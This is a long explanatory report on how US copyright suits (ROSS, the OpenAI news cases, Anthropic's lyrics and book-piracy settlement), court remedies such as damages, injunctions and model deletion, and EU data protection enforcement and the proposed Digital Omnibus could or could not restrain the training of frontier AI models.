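The reply is only partly convincing, because what buyers pay depends partly on how they expect courts to rule. A developer may sign a license to end or avoid a lawsuit. It may also be paying for something other than permission to train, such as access to paywalled articles. Baker Botts expects judges to face both problems and compares them to patent cases, in which courts have long argued over whether an old license is a fair guide to the price of a new one.

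The firm also suggests that the decisions can be reconciled, because the Third Circuit had already found ROSS's purpose barely transformative before it considered licensing. Lost licensing fees may matter only after a developer has lost on the question of purpose. On that reading, *ROSS* offers little to authors who sue chatbot developers. If judges read it more broadly, developers have reason to be careful about signing licenses, since each one could help a copyright owner prove that a market exists.

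### The OpenAI litigation and the Justice Department

A federal court in Manhattan has combined many suits against OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, including those brought by the New York Times, other news publishers and book authors. On 4 September 2026 OpenAI asked the judge, Sidney Stein, for summary judgment that pretraining on news articles is fair use.

Three days earlier, the US Department of Justice had taken OpenAI's side in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a filing in which the government gives its view of a case it is not part of. The department asked the court to judge training separately from anything the model later produces. It argued that training shows the public nothing, so it cannot replace a newspaper article. In its view, a newspaper can sue if ChatGPT reproduces one of its articles, but not if ChatGPT writes a different article that competes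 for the same readers, because copyright does not protect a genre.

The department therefore called Chhabria's view of market harm "deeply flawed." It pointed out that Joan Didion, as a teenager, typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It argued that, by Chhabria's logic, she would have owed Hemingway something every time she published. The comparison leaves out Chhabria's concern about quantity, since Didion could not have produced books nearly as fast as an AI model can.

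The department also argued that national security was at stake. The government wants AI for analyzing intelligence, improving weapons and advising commanders, and foreign adversaries want it for similar purposes. The department said that legal rules that make AI much harder to develop in the United States would help adversaries that have no such rules. It added that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licenses. If so, the companies with the most capable models could pay and keep training, which weakens the claim that licensing would hold the country back. The department took no position on whether licensing was feasible, but said it would at least hamper innovation.

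The Justice Department's statement covers only the use of works in training, not how a developer acquires and stores them, according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security*. The government's position is therefore compatible with Alsup's ruling against the pirated library.

The copyright scholar Matthew Sag agrees with most of the statement but thinks it separates training from output too strictly. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces new stories with Rowling's characters, settings and plots. He argues that it would be artificial to say those stories are no evidence of why the developer copied the novels. Ordinary chatbots are very different from this model, and he gives little weight to the rare cases in which someone has coaxed one into repeating an article. Sag would be surprised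 if a judge cited national security as a reason to favor one reading of the Copyright Act, though he suspects it could influence judges less openly. Judge Stein is free to ignore the statement.

Sag thinks the department understated how hard it is to license training data at scale. He argues that licensing can work for a few valuable collections, but that nobody can negotiate licenses for the trillions of tokens a leading model needs. This makes copyright look like a much stronger brake, because if every text required a license and developers could get licenses for only a small fraction, they would face something like the 90 percent cut in data.

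ROSS brought the statement to the Third Circuit's attention, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World noted. The court answered in footnote 7 that the department's concerns did not apply to a tool that generates nothing new.

The Justice Department also disagrees with the government's own copyright experts. In its May 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not. Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation* lists the factors the Office thought mattered, including the source of the works, the purpose of the model, its outputs and the market for licenses. The Office thought noncommercial research was likely to be fair use if the model did not reproduce the works, but that copying pirated works to produce competing content was unlikely to qualify. It also endorsed a form of the market dilution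 theory, but it saw licensing deals emerging in some sectors and considered government intervention premature.

The Justice Department called the Office's reasoning on dilution "threadbare" and told the court it deserved no deference. The dispute is partly about who runs the Office. The Trump administration tried to remove its head, Shira Perlmutter, shortly after the report came out. She sued, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court left in place an order that keeps her in office while the case continues. The report is still preliminary, although the Office has said it expects no substantive change to its conclusions.

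In their 23 October response to OpenAI and Microsoft, the news publishers argue that the companies copied articles to deliver news to readers, the same purpose the publishers have, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They also say that the companies' own experts admit the models did not need news articles to generalize, so the companies had no justification for copying them. The second argument resembles the Third Circuit's remark about ease. It may be a good legal argument, but it makes the publishers' suit a weak brake, because if the models did not need the articles, OpenAI would lose little capability by giving them up. The experiment in which Fan and colleagues removed news publishers' text from a small model's training data also suggests this.

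The publishers and OpenAI also disagree about Browse, the ChatGPT feature that reads live web pages. OpenAI says websites that did not opt out gave implied permission. The publishers reply that copyright does not require owners to opt out and that they objected anyway, by blocking crawlers and suing. The Rio Times found no ruling on any of these motions as of 5 November.

### The music publishers' case

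Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO have brought two suits against Anthropic over song lyrics, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic* (2026). The first, filed in 2023, concerns training on the lyrics of about 500 songs and Claude's reproduction of those lyrics. In the second, filed in January 2026 and covering more than 20,000 songs, the publishers accuse Anthropic of downloading lyrics from pirate libraries.

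In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics while the 2023 case continued. She found that money could compensate the publishers for any harm. She also noted that the market for training licenses had grown during the lawsuit, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers ‘remain very confident’ of winning Anthropic case*. A growing licensing market can therefore weaken a copyright owner's request to stop the training, even if it helps the owner argue that the training was not fair use.

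Lee heard arguments on fair use on 21 October 2026. The publishers have adopted Chhabria's dilution theory. To support it, their lawyer said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for new lyrics in six months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*. Anthropic's lawyer answered that demand for the publishers' lyrics had not fallen and that the publishers could not name a single instance of harm. The number of requests shows that people use Claude to write songs, but not that anyone listened to those songs instead of the publishers', which dilution would require.

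Lee questioned the publishers' claim about the market and seemed open to the fair use defense (Atkins 2026, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At another hearing nine days later, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output in dispute (Atkins 2026, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). On 4 November a judge dismissed the claims over the 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint (Atkins 2026, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

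### Which rulings would restrain future training

If Alder Press sued over its pirated catalog and the judge followed Alsup, it could collect money for the pirated copies but could not stop the developer from training on purchased ones. A later ruling against downloading pirated books for training, even briefly, would add little, since these rules govern how developers acquire data.

Chhabria's theory would let Alder object to the training no matter how the developer got the books. Alder would need evidence that AI-written histories were taking sales from its own, such as sales falling most on the subjects with the most AI-written books. With that evidence it might win, and the developer would then have to license the books or leave them out of its training data. No court has yet ruled against a developer on this theory.

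*ROSS* also concerns the training itself. ROSS bought its memos from a supplier and still lost. But the decision protects a copyright owner against a competitor that trains a non-generative tool to do the same job as the original work, and that description doesn't easily fit a general-purpose chatbot. Alder could cite the court's view of licensing markets, although a judge who found the training highly transformative might give it no weight.

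Claims over what a model produces mostly affect deployment. In April 2025 Judge Stein dismissed one such claim after finding that ChatGPT's short summaries were not substantially similar to the original news articles (Diab 2026, *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries*). Even if a publisher won such a claim, the developer could filter outputs or change its search feature without changing the model's training data.

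Stein's ruling on pretraining could have a larger effect. If he simply denies OpenAI's motion, fair use would probably go to trial, and the denial alone would not stop OpenAI from training. If he holds that pretraining on unlicensed news articles infringes copyright, OpenAI would have to license the articles or train later models without them to avoid further liability. Other developers would face pressure to do the same, but judges elsewhere could disagree with him, and OpenAI would almost certainly appeal.

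## What courts can order, and what it costs a developer

If Alder Press wins its suit over the pirated catalog, an award of money alone would not stop the next training run, but an injunction or an order to destroy a model might. US copyright suits over AI have so far led mostly to payments, and the largest, $1.5 billion, did not take any model out of use.

### Damages without proof of loss

A copyright owner who wins can claim actual losses plus any profit the infringer made from the work. Both are hard to prove for one book among millions. The owner can instead choose *statutory damages*, a sum per work that falls within a range fixed by law and requires no proof of actual loss. The United States Code's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies* (2010) sets the ordinary range at $750 to $30,000. The award can rise to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was willful, or fall to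 $200 if the infringer proves that it had no reason to think it was infringing.

The award is per work, no matter how many times the developer copied each one. Alder's 40,000 books would therefore bring $30 million at the ordinary minimum and at most $6 billion.

Alder can claim these sums only for books it registered with the U.S. Copyright Office in time. The United States Code generally allows statutory damages and attorney's fees only if the owner registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication. An author who registers later can still sue for actual damages, but for one pirated copy these may amount to little more than the price of the book, and few lawyers would take that case.

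### How a class changes the stakes

Three authors who sue over one book each can win at most $450,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. In a *class action*, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same kind of claim. The case can proceed this way only if a judge *certifies* the class, which means agreeing that the claims are similar enough to try together.

In July 2025 Judge Alsup certified a class of copyright owners whose books Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. He left out a third collection, Books3, because its records were too poor to identify the books. PPC Land's *Anthropic appeals largest copyright class action certification* put the number of claimants at up to seven million and the possible damages at hundreds of billions of dollars.

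Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that the company had raised $15 billion and expected no more than $5 billion in revenue that year. A defendant that loses at trial usually has to post a bond to delay payment while it appeals. Rao thought Anthropic was "very unlikely" to get a bond for the full amount, so a large verdict could have ruined the company before an appeals court reviewed it. The law professor Edward Lee used Anthropic's Claude to simulate thousands of outcomes. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s piracy could make its copyright battle existential*, he estimated that if Anthropic lost, damages had a 95 percent chance of exceeding $1 billion and a 59 percent chance of exceeding $10 billion, though these estimates depend on the simulation's assumptions.

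Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review the class certification. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025) reported that the company complained of "inordinate pressure" to settle regardless of the merits. JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025) reported that Alsup had already rejected the argument that enormous damages should prevent a class. He later wrote that if the company lost big, it would be "because what it did wrong was also big."

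Anthropic was right about the pressure to settle, but the merits also mattered. It had already lost its fair use defense for the pirated library, and Alsup thought the authors had a strong case on the downloading. Authors Alliance (2025), which supported Anthropic's petition, warned that the threat of ruin would force a settlement and leave important questions about AI and copyright undecided. The two sides agreed on terms that August, before the Ninth Circuit had acted on the petition. Certification made the claim large enough to threaten Anthropic and made a settlement likely before any higher court could set a rule for other developers.

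### The Anthropic settlement

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a $1.5 billion fund for 482,460 books, or about $3,000 per book before fees. That is four times the ordinary minimum. The number of books is about 7 percent of the seven million copies that Anthropic downloaded from the two collections. The list includes only books with a timely registration and a standard book number or Amazon identifier, and it counts each book once.

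Owners claimed 449,731 of the books. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, the law firms that represent the class, reported in their *Status Report* (2026) that Anthropic had paid $1.05 billion by September 2026 and owes the remaining $450 million by September 2027. The firms planned to send a first payment of about $2,200 per book by 15 November. The two appeals filed on time concern only lawyers' fees.

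Publishers will receive much of this money, because authors and publishers usually split each payment equally while their contract is in force. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and could receive about $21 million, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading and copying of the listed books, including copying for training. They kept any claims over what its models produce and over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onward. The settlement gives Anthropic no license for future training (Lieff Cabraser, *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval*, 2025). An owner could sue again if Anthropic trained on a listed book in the future, although Alsup's reasoning would protect the company if it had bought the copy.

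Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, except material it has a legal duty to preserve. The deadline was 30 days after final judgment, according to Courthouse News' *Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion copyright settlement to authors, publishers*.

The settlement did not require Anthropic to withdraw any model. One objector asked for the deletion of AI models, and another wanted an end to training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín overruled both objections because they asked for more than the settlement could provide. Anthropic had also stated that it did not train any of its commercially released language models on any part of the two collections. If so, even an order to delete every model trained on those files would not have affected its products. The statement does not cover models that Anthropic never released, or training on Books3.

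When Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, that sum was at least 30 percent of the revenue the company expected for 2025, or about 110 days' worth, and a tenth of all the money it had raised. By the end of July 2026, its annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, according to a single source cited by Reuters. At that rate, the whole settlement equals about eight days of revenue, and the final installment about two and a half.

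The settlement could still have delayed some of Anthropic's work in 2025, because it exceeds the low end of the one to ten billion dollars that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* projected for the compute in a future training run. But Anthropic could pay in installments over two years while its revenue grew, and it could look for new investors. Transformer noted that days after Alsup sent the case to trial, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff the company would accept money from Gulf states. The timing may be a coincidence, but a developer that fears a large judgment may respond by accepting investors it used to refuse, without reducing its training.

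The settlement cost $3,000 per pirated book, while a used copy costs a few dollars, so developers have a strong reason to buy their books but little reason to train less. The law firm Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) notes that Anthropic's liability grew with the size of its pirated collection, not the sophistication of its technology. A developer could train a much more dangerous model on purchased books and owe nothing for piracy.

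Some owners wanted more than the settlement offered. The court accepted 350 timely requests to leave the class, covering 1,802 books, and Writer Beware reports that about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own suits. Even if owners won the maximum for all 1,802 books, the total would be about $270 million.

### The news publishers' claims against OpenAI

The news publishers suing OpenAI assert 10.8 million works and ask for damages per article, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Multiplying that number by the statutory amounts gives a very wide range. The total also depends heavily on what counts as a work. The last column of the table shows the range in a hypothetical case where a court treats each newspaper issue as one work and each issue contains 100 articles.

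| Award per work | 10.8 million articles | 108,000 issues |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $8.1 billion | $81 million |
| $3,000 (approximate Anthropic settlement rate) | $32.4 billion | $324 million |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $324 billion | $3.24 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if willful) | $1.62 trillion | $16.2 billion |

These totals are not forecasts, because the number of works that count could be smaller. The statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and OpenAI could argue that a daily newspaper is a compilation. The publishers could respond that they also publish each article separately online. The registration requirement could reduce the number further, as it did in the Anthropic case, where the list of books was much shorter than the count of downloaded files.

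The $150,000 award in the bottom row also requires proof of willfulness. OpenAI could respond that it believed its training was fair use. The Justice Department shares that view, and two trial judges have accepted it for other developers' models. If Judge Stein agrees that pretraining was fair use, OpenAI would owe no damages for it. If OpenAI loses, it may settle for a fraction of the potential damages or argue that the total is unconstitutional. Martínez-Olguín's order quotes an earlier court's warning that statutory damages for a very large class can raise a due process problem, because the punishment may be too severe under the Constitution.

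A trillion-dollar judgment would bankrupt almost any company, which is partly why the case is unlikely to end with one. The publishers want to be paid, and they would get less from a bankrupt OpenAI than from a solvent one that licenses their work. Bankruptcy also might not stop the technology, since creditors could sell the company's chips and models to another developer.

### Injunctions

Federal law allows a court to grant an injunction "on such terms as it may deem reasonable" to prevent infringement, and the order applies throughout the United States. A copyright owner does not get one automatically by winning. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test federal courts also apply to copyright, the Supreme Court held that the owner must show four things:

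1. It has suffered an irreparable injury.
2. Money and other legal remedies cannot adequately compensate for that injury.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides favors an injunction.
4. An injunction would not harm the public interest.

Alder would struggle with the first two if it had licensed its books to another developer, because the license would suggest a price for its loss. Judge Lee reasoned similarly when she refused to stop Anthropic from training on song lyrics while the lawsuit over them continued. A publisher that refuses to license at any price would have a better argument. An owner who relies on market dilution might too, because it is hard to calculate what a new novelist loses when readers never discover her books.

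The other two parts depend on what Alder asks for. Leaving its books out of future datasets would burden the developer very little, so a judge might well agree. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use would be a much greater hardship, especially if Alder's books made up a tiny part of the training data. The Justice Department's national security argument would also fit more naturally here than in the fair use analysis, because the public interest is an explicit part of the test.

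An injunction would normally protect only the works in the case, such as Alder's 40,000 books. An injunction for a class of copyright owners could cover far more, but Judge Alsup certified the Anthropic class under the part of the federal rules that courts use mainly for damages.

Even a broad injunction might lead only to a payment. Suppose a judge barred a developer from offering its main model until it removed the influence of Alder's books, which would require $1 billion of retraining. The developer would rather pay Alder $100 million for permission, and Alder would probably accept, since that is far more than it could expect to earn from selling the books. The order can therefore mainly give the owner more bargaining power over a license. It is more likely to stay in force when many owners would have to agree or when some refuse to sell.

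Courts outside the United States may already have restrained one large developer. The Rio Times mentions court orders that suspended new terms from Meta, according to the Brazilian and Norwegian media groups that sued. This is weak evidence because the outlet's automated newsroom system produced the article and the outlet had not seen the court files. If the orders exist as the media groups describe them, they bind a frontier developer before any damages trial. But they only prevent Meta from relying on the suspended terms, and would not by themselves stop it from training on other data or require it to delete a model.

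### Destroying a model

A *model deletion order* requires a company to destroy a model because of how it obtained the training data. US copyright law has no rule written for models, but courts can impound infringing copies during a case and, in a final judgment, order the destruction of those copies and of "plates, molds, matrices, masters, tapes, film negatives, or other articles" used to reproduce them.

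Pirated book files clearly fall under this rule, but it is much less certain that a model does. If a model can reproduce long passages of Alder's books, Alder could argue that the weights contain a copy, or at least that they are an article that can be used to make one. The argument is weaker for a model that learned general patterns of language from the books but cannot reproduce their text. If the training was fair use, it did not infringe and so could not justify an order to destroy the model.

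Judges can also choose a remedy milder than destruction. According to the congressional report on the law, they may order any "reasonable disposition" of infringing articles, partly to avoid needless waste. If a model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, a judge would probably consider requiring output filters or the removal of the disputed files from later datasets before ordering the model destroyed.

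The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has obtained model deletion orders in cases about personal data. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models and algorithms developed with its users' photos. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. Both orders came from settlements, and neither company was a frontier developer. The orders show that an agency can demand that a company delete a model as well as its data, but authors cannot use the commission's powers to enforce their copyrights.

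No US court or agency appears to have ordered a developer to destroy a frontier model. Under such an order, the developer would lose the money it spent on the training run and would need weeks or months to repeat it. It would keep its chips, staff, software and the rest of its data, so it could train a replacement without the disputed works.

Lawsuits are also slow compared with how long a model stays in use. Anthropic began downloading pirated books in early 2021, the authors sued in August 2024, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. Anthropic first released Claude to the public in March 2023 and had released seven successive versions by the summer of 2025. By the time a court ordered a developer to delete a model trained on contested books, the developer would probably have replaced it several times. To slow current development, the order would also have to cover newer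 models trained on the same books or on text the deleted model had written.

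## What data protection law can stop

Privacy regulators can act much faster than copyright courts. On 20 March 2023, a data breach at OpenAI let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. Within ten days, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had opened an investigation and temporarily banned the service. Since then, European regulators have kept two chatbots out of Italy and got two companies to stop training on their European users' posts. No European regulator appears to have made a developer delete a frontier model.

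### Personal data in scraped text

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable person, including information that is already public. News articles, forum posts and personal websites contain a lot of it, so a developer needs one of six legal grounds to collect this text and train on it. Consent is one, but no developer can ask everyone who appears on the web. Developers mostly rely on *legitimate interest*, which lets a company use personal data without consent if it passes a three-step test.

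The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose job is to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across Europe, has explained how the test works for AI models. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a developer has to show that:

1. It has a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, clearly stated and real.
2. It needs the data for that purpose and has no less intrusive way to achieve it.
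3. The interests and rights of the people in the data do not override its own.

Suppose a woman named Marta asked for advice about her debts on a public forum in 2014, under her own name, and a developer now scrapes the forum to train a chatbot. The developer should pass the first step, since the EDPB gives building a conversational assistant as an example of a legitimate interest. The second step is harder, because the developer may need examples of how people write about debt but probably doesn't need Marta's name.

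The third step depends partly on what Marta could reasonably expect. She knew strangers could read her post, but in 2014 she could hardly have guessed that a company would train a chatbot on it. The developer can improve its position with extra safeguards. The EDPB suggests replacing real names with fake ones, skipping websites that bar crawlers, and giving people time to object between collecting the data and using it. A developer that does all this can still train on most of the text.

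The law is stricter about sensitive information, such as health data. If Marta wrote that her debts began with a cancer diagnosis, legitimate interest would not be enough, and the developer would also need an exception. One exception covers information that people have clearly chosen to make public, but the EDPB warns that finding something on a public page does not prove they chose this. A web-scale dataset must contain a huge number of these passages, and no filter will catch them all. Strict enforcement of this rule could obstruct web scraping more than the three-step test does.

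### Why erasure is hard after training

Marta can object to the use of her data for reasons specific to her situation. The developer then has to stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue or needs the data for a legal claim. If it used her data unlawfully, she can also ask the developer to erase it, subject to some conditions.

If someone objects to the use of her post before training, the developer can delete it from the dataset. Even many objections would remove little text. If a million Europeans objected, and each had written 100,000 words in public, the developer would lose about 125 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of a 15-trillion-token training set.

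After training, the model contains no separate record of Marta's post to delete. The training software made tiny changes to many weights when it processed the post, and every later adjustment started from those changed weights. Subtracting the original changes would not undo their effect on the later adjustments.

The surest method is to delete the post from the dataset and retrain the model from scratch. That costs about as much as the first training run, so no developer could do it for every request. *Machine unlearning* is a family of cheaper methods meant to turn the existing model into roughly what it would have been without the data. A developer could, for example, train the model further until it no longer connects Marta's name with her debts. But it is difficult to prove that the information is gone, because a differently worded question might still bring it out.

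A developer can also filter the model's answers. TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l'UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l'AI* (2026) points out that this lowers the risk of disclosure but leaves the information in the model. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object "largely theoretical" once a model has learned from the data. The developer can filter the current model's answers and leave Marta's post out of the next dataset without interrupting its work. A regulator that insisted on erasure from the model itself could force the developer to retrain it.

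### When a model itself contains personal data

The EDPB said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that national regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. The Irish Data Protection Commission had asked the board in September about an argument developers could make, that a model contains no personal data because it is only a set of numbers.

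A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about people in its training set, or obtain it by asking the model questions. Regulators have to consider every method someone is reasonably likely to use, including attacks by people with direct access to the weights. Read literally, this standard is hard for a general chatbot to meet, because it can answer questions about many real people from memory.

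The board then considered models that were trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, the violation counts against the developer when it relies on legitimate interest to keep using the model. Another company that deploys the model has to check whether the developer broke the law, and it would struggle to plead ignorance after a regulator or court had found a violation. A developer could therefore also lose its European business customers after a single ruling.

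If a developer can make its model truly anonymous, the GDPR would no longer apply to the model's operation, although a regulator could still penalize the original training. This gives developers a reason to invest in preventing models from revealing personal data, but not to train less.

The strongest remedy in the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) opinion is deleting the model. A regulator can fine a developer, temporarily restrict its use of data, or order it to erase the unlawful part of a dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. US model deletion orders have come from settlements with much smaller AI developers, but the EDPB describes a power that European regulators could use against a frontier developer.

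The deletion order would have to be proportionate, though. Regulators can consider the cost, the technical difficulty, the amount of personal data, the seriousness of the violation and whether retraining would solve the problem. A developer could therefore resist deletion on much the same grounds as in a copyright case.

### What regulators have done

Most of the main European interventions ended in an agreement or a change to the product. The dates and outcomes come mainly from the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

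| Regulator and company | Date | Measure | Length | What it affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and OpenAI | March 2023 | Temporary ban on ChatGPT | Weeks | The product in Italy |
| Ireland and Meta | June 2024 | Agreement to pause | Nearly a year, until May 2025 | Training on public posts by adults in Europe |
| Ireland and X | August 2024 | Urgent court application, then an agreement | Permanent | Training of Grok on EU users' public posts |
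| Italy and OpenAI | November 2024 | Fine of €15 million and an order to run a media campaign | No interruption | Neither training nor the product |
| Italy and DeepSeek | 2025 | Ban on the chatbot | Still in force in March 2026 | The product in Italy |

During Italy's ChatGPT ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let users opt out of training and added age checks. These were improvements, but OpenAI did not have to withdraw or retrain the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, remained blocked in Italy because it did not engage with the GDPR's requirements.

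The Irish regulator had more effect on training. Many technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and under the GDPR's *one-stop-shop* rule, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU office leads enforcement. After intensive talks with the Irish regulator, Meta agreed to delay training its language models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. It went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, measures to remove identifying details, and filters on the models' output.

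The regulator was tougher on X, asking the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop the company from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September 2024, a month after it began.

In both Irish cases, the posts came from the company's own platform, so the company could tell its users about the training and exclude their posts. Meta agreed to delay its training, which later went ahead, while X was already using the posts when the regulator went to court. A developer that scrapes text often has no relationship with the people it describes, and may have collected their data long before a regulator hears about it. None of the interventions in the table stopped a developer from using scraped web text, which matters much more for pretraining than platform posts do.

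During the pause, Meta also continued to develop models using text other than European users' posts, and it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The pause may have made Meta's models somewhat worse at European languages or less familiar with local affairs.

### The Italian fine and its annulment

The Garante also fined OpenAI for its conduct before the ban. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported in December 2024 that the authority had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The authority also faulted the company for failing to inform people properly, not reporting the 2023 breach to it, and having no age checks.

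OpenAI challenged the decision, and the Court of Rome suspended it in March 2025. The court annulled it on 18 March 2026, along with the order for a media campaign. The court's reasons, published on 28 May, concerned jurisdiction. The court did not examine the alleged violations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's summary of the judgment.

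OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT. The Irish company it set up in February 2024 brought it under the one-stop-shop rule before the Garante issued its fine. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) calls this kind of outcome a structural weakness in European enforcement. A developer can open an office during an investigation and leave the original regulator without authority to finish it.

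Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023. By March 2026 none of them had issued a final decision about the launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. The only fine was the Italian one, which OpenAI no longer had to pay. The Garante had not yet decided whether to appeal.

In the same week, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon over targeted advertising. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. This suggests that a regulator would have to prepare very carefully before ordering the deletion of a frontier model, although the case was not about AI.

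### The Digital Omnibus

While regulators struggled to defend their fines, EU governments were negotiating over whether to relax the law. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, published the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would explicitly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Another provision would create an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training incidentally. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data.

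The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, changed its position on Article 88c several times. A February 2026 draft kept the article. In April, member states opposed it so firmly that Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as settled. A May draft moved the idea to a *recital*, an explanatory passage at the start of a law. Ireland, which took over the Council's presidency in July, restored the article in September as Article 88 bis, as European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) recounts.

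On 21 October the Council agreed on its position. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The Council kept the existing definition of personal data but added a provision on *pseudonymized* data, in which a code or label replaces a person's name. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same data could be personal for the company that holds it but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone. A developer could find it easier to buy such data.

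Accounts differ on how much Article 88 bis would change. The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports noyb's reading that companies would be presumed to have an interest that outweighs people's rights. TecnoAndroid, by contrast, reports that developing or running an AI system would not count as a legitimate interest on its own, and that the company would still have to show why it needed the data and weigh the effect on people.

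The analysis in European Law Blog falls between these two readings. The three-step test would remain, and the EDPB already accepts that legitimate interest can cover AI training. But a law that endorses a whole technology in advance could influence how regulators apply the later steps. This view seems more plausible than noyb's, although the Council did weaken one protection. The Commission had proposed letting people object to AI training without giving a reason, but the Council returned to the ordinary right to object, which a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

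The exception for sensitive data might help developers more than Article 88 bis would, because no existing exception clearly covers the medical histories and political opinions in scraped web data. But a recital excludes sensitive information that people give directly to an AI system while using it.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November. It expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. The EU's Court of Justice could later strike down the result, as it has done with other laws that weakened privacy. Even so, the Omnibus shows how insecure this brake is, because governments began to loosen the rule before any regulator had used it to stop a frontier training run.

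Some other changes could make it harder to investigate companies. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study by the European Trade Union Institute, which applied the proposals to earlier disputes over workers' data. In 2023 drivers for Uber and Ola won access to information about the software that managed them. The study found that, under the proposals, companies could more easily refuse such requests if workers wanted evidence for an employment dispute.

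### Whether privacy law has more force than copyright

Regulators appear to get results faster than copyright plaintiffs. The authors who sued Anthropic in August 2024 waited almost two years for final approval of their settlement. The Irish regulator took X to court that same month and had the company's agreement by September. The music publishers failed to get an early order against Anthropic because money could compensate them, whereas the Irish regulator did not have to put a monetary value on privacy to obtain its agreements with Meta and X.

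But how quickly a regulator can act depends on when it learns of the problem. Italy's regulator acted ten days after the data breach, but this was four months after ChatGPT's launch and long after the training had finished. The later investigation took until November 2024. A regulator can suspend a service quickly but may need years to prove that the developer trained the model unlawfully.

Data protection law has put much less financial pressure on AI developers than copyright has. Anthropic's settlement with book authors was about a hundred times the Italian fine, which the court annulled. The Amazon penalty shows that regulators are willing to impose far larger fines, but also that such fines may not survive an appeal.

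Skeptics doubt that privacy law could slow AI, arguing that it mostly delays regional releases. The Italian cases fit this description. People in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for a few weeks while people elsewhere continued to use it, and DeepSeek could keep improving its models for users in other countries. The Irish cases went further because they changed what two companies could train on, but they covered only European users' posts. A developer can respond to such restrictions by releasing a product later in Europe or by leaving Europeans' posts out of its training data.

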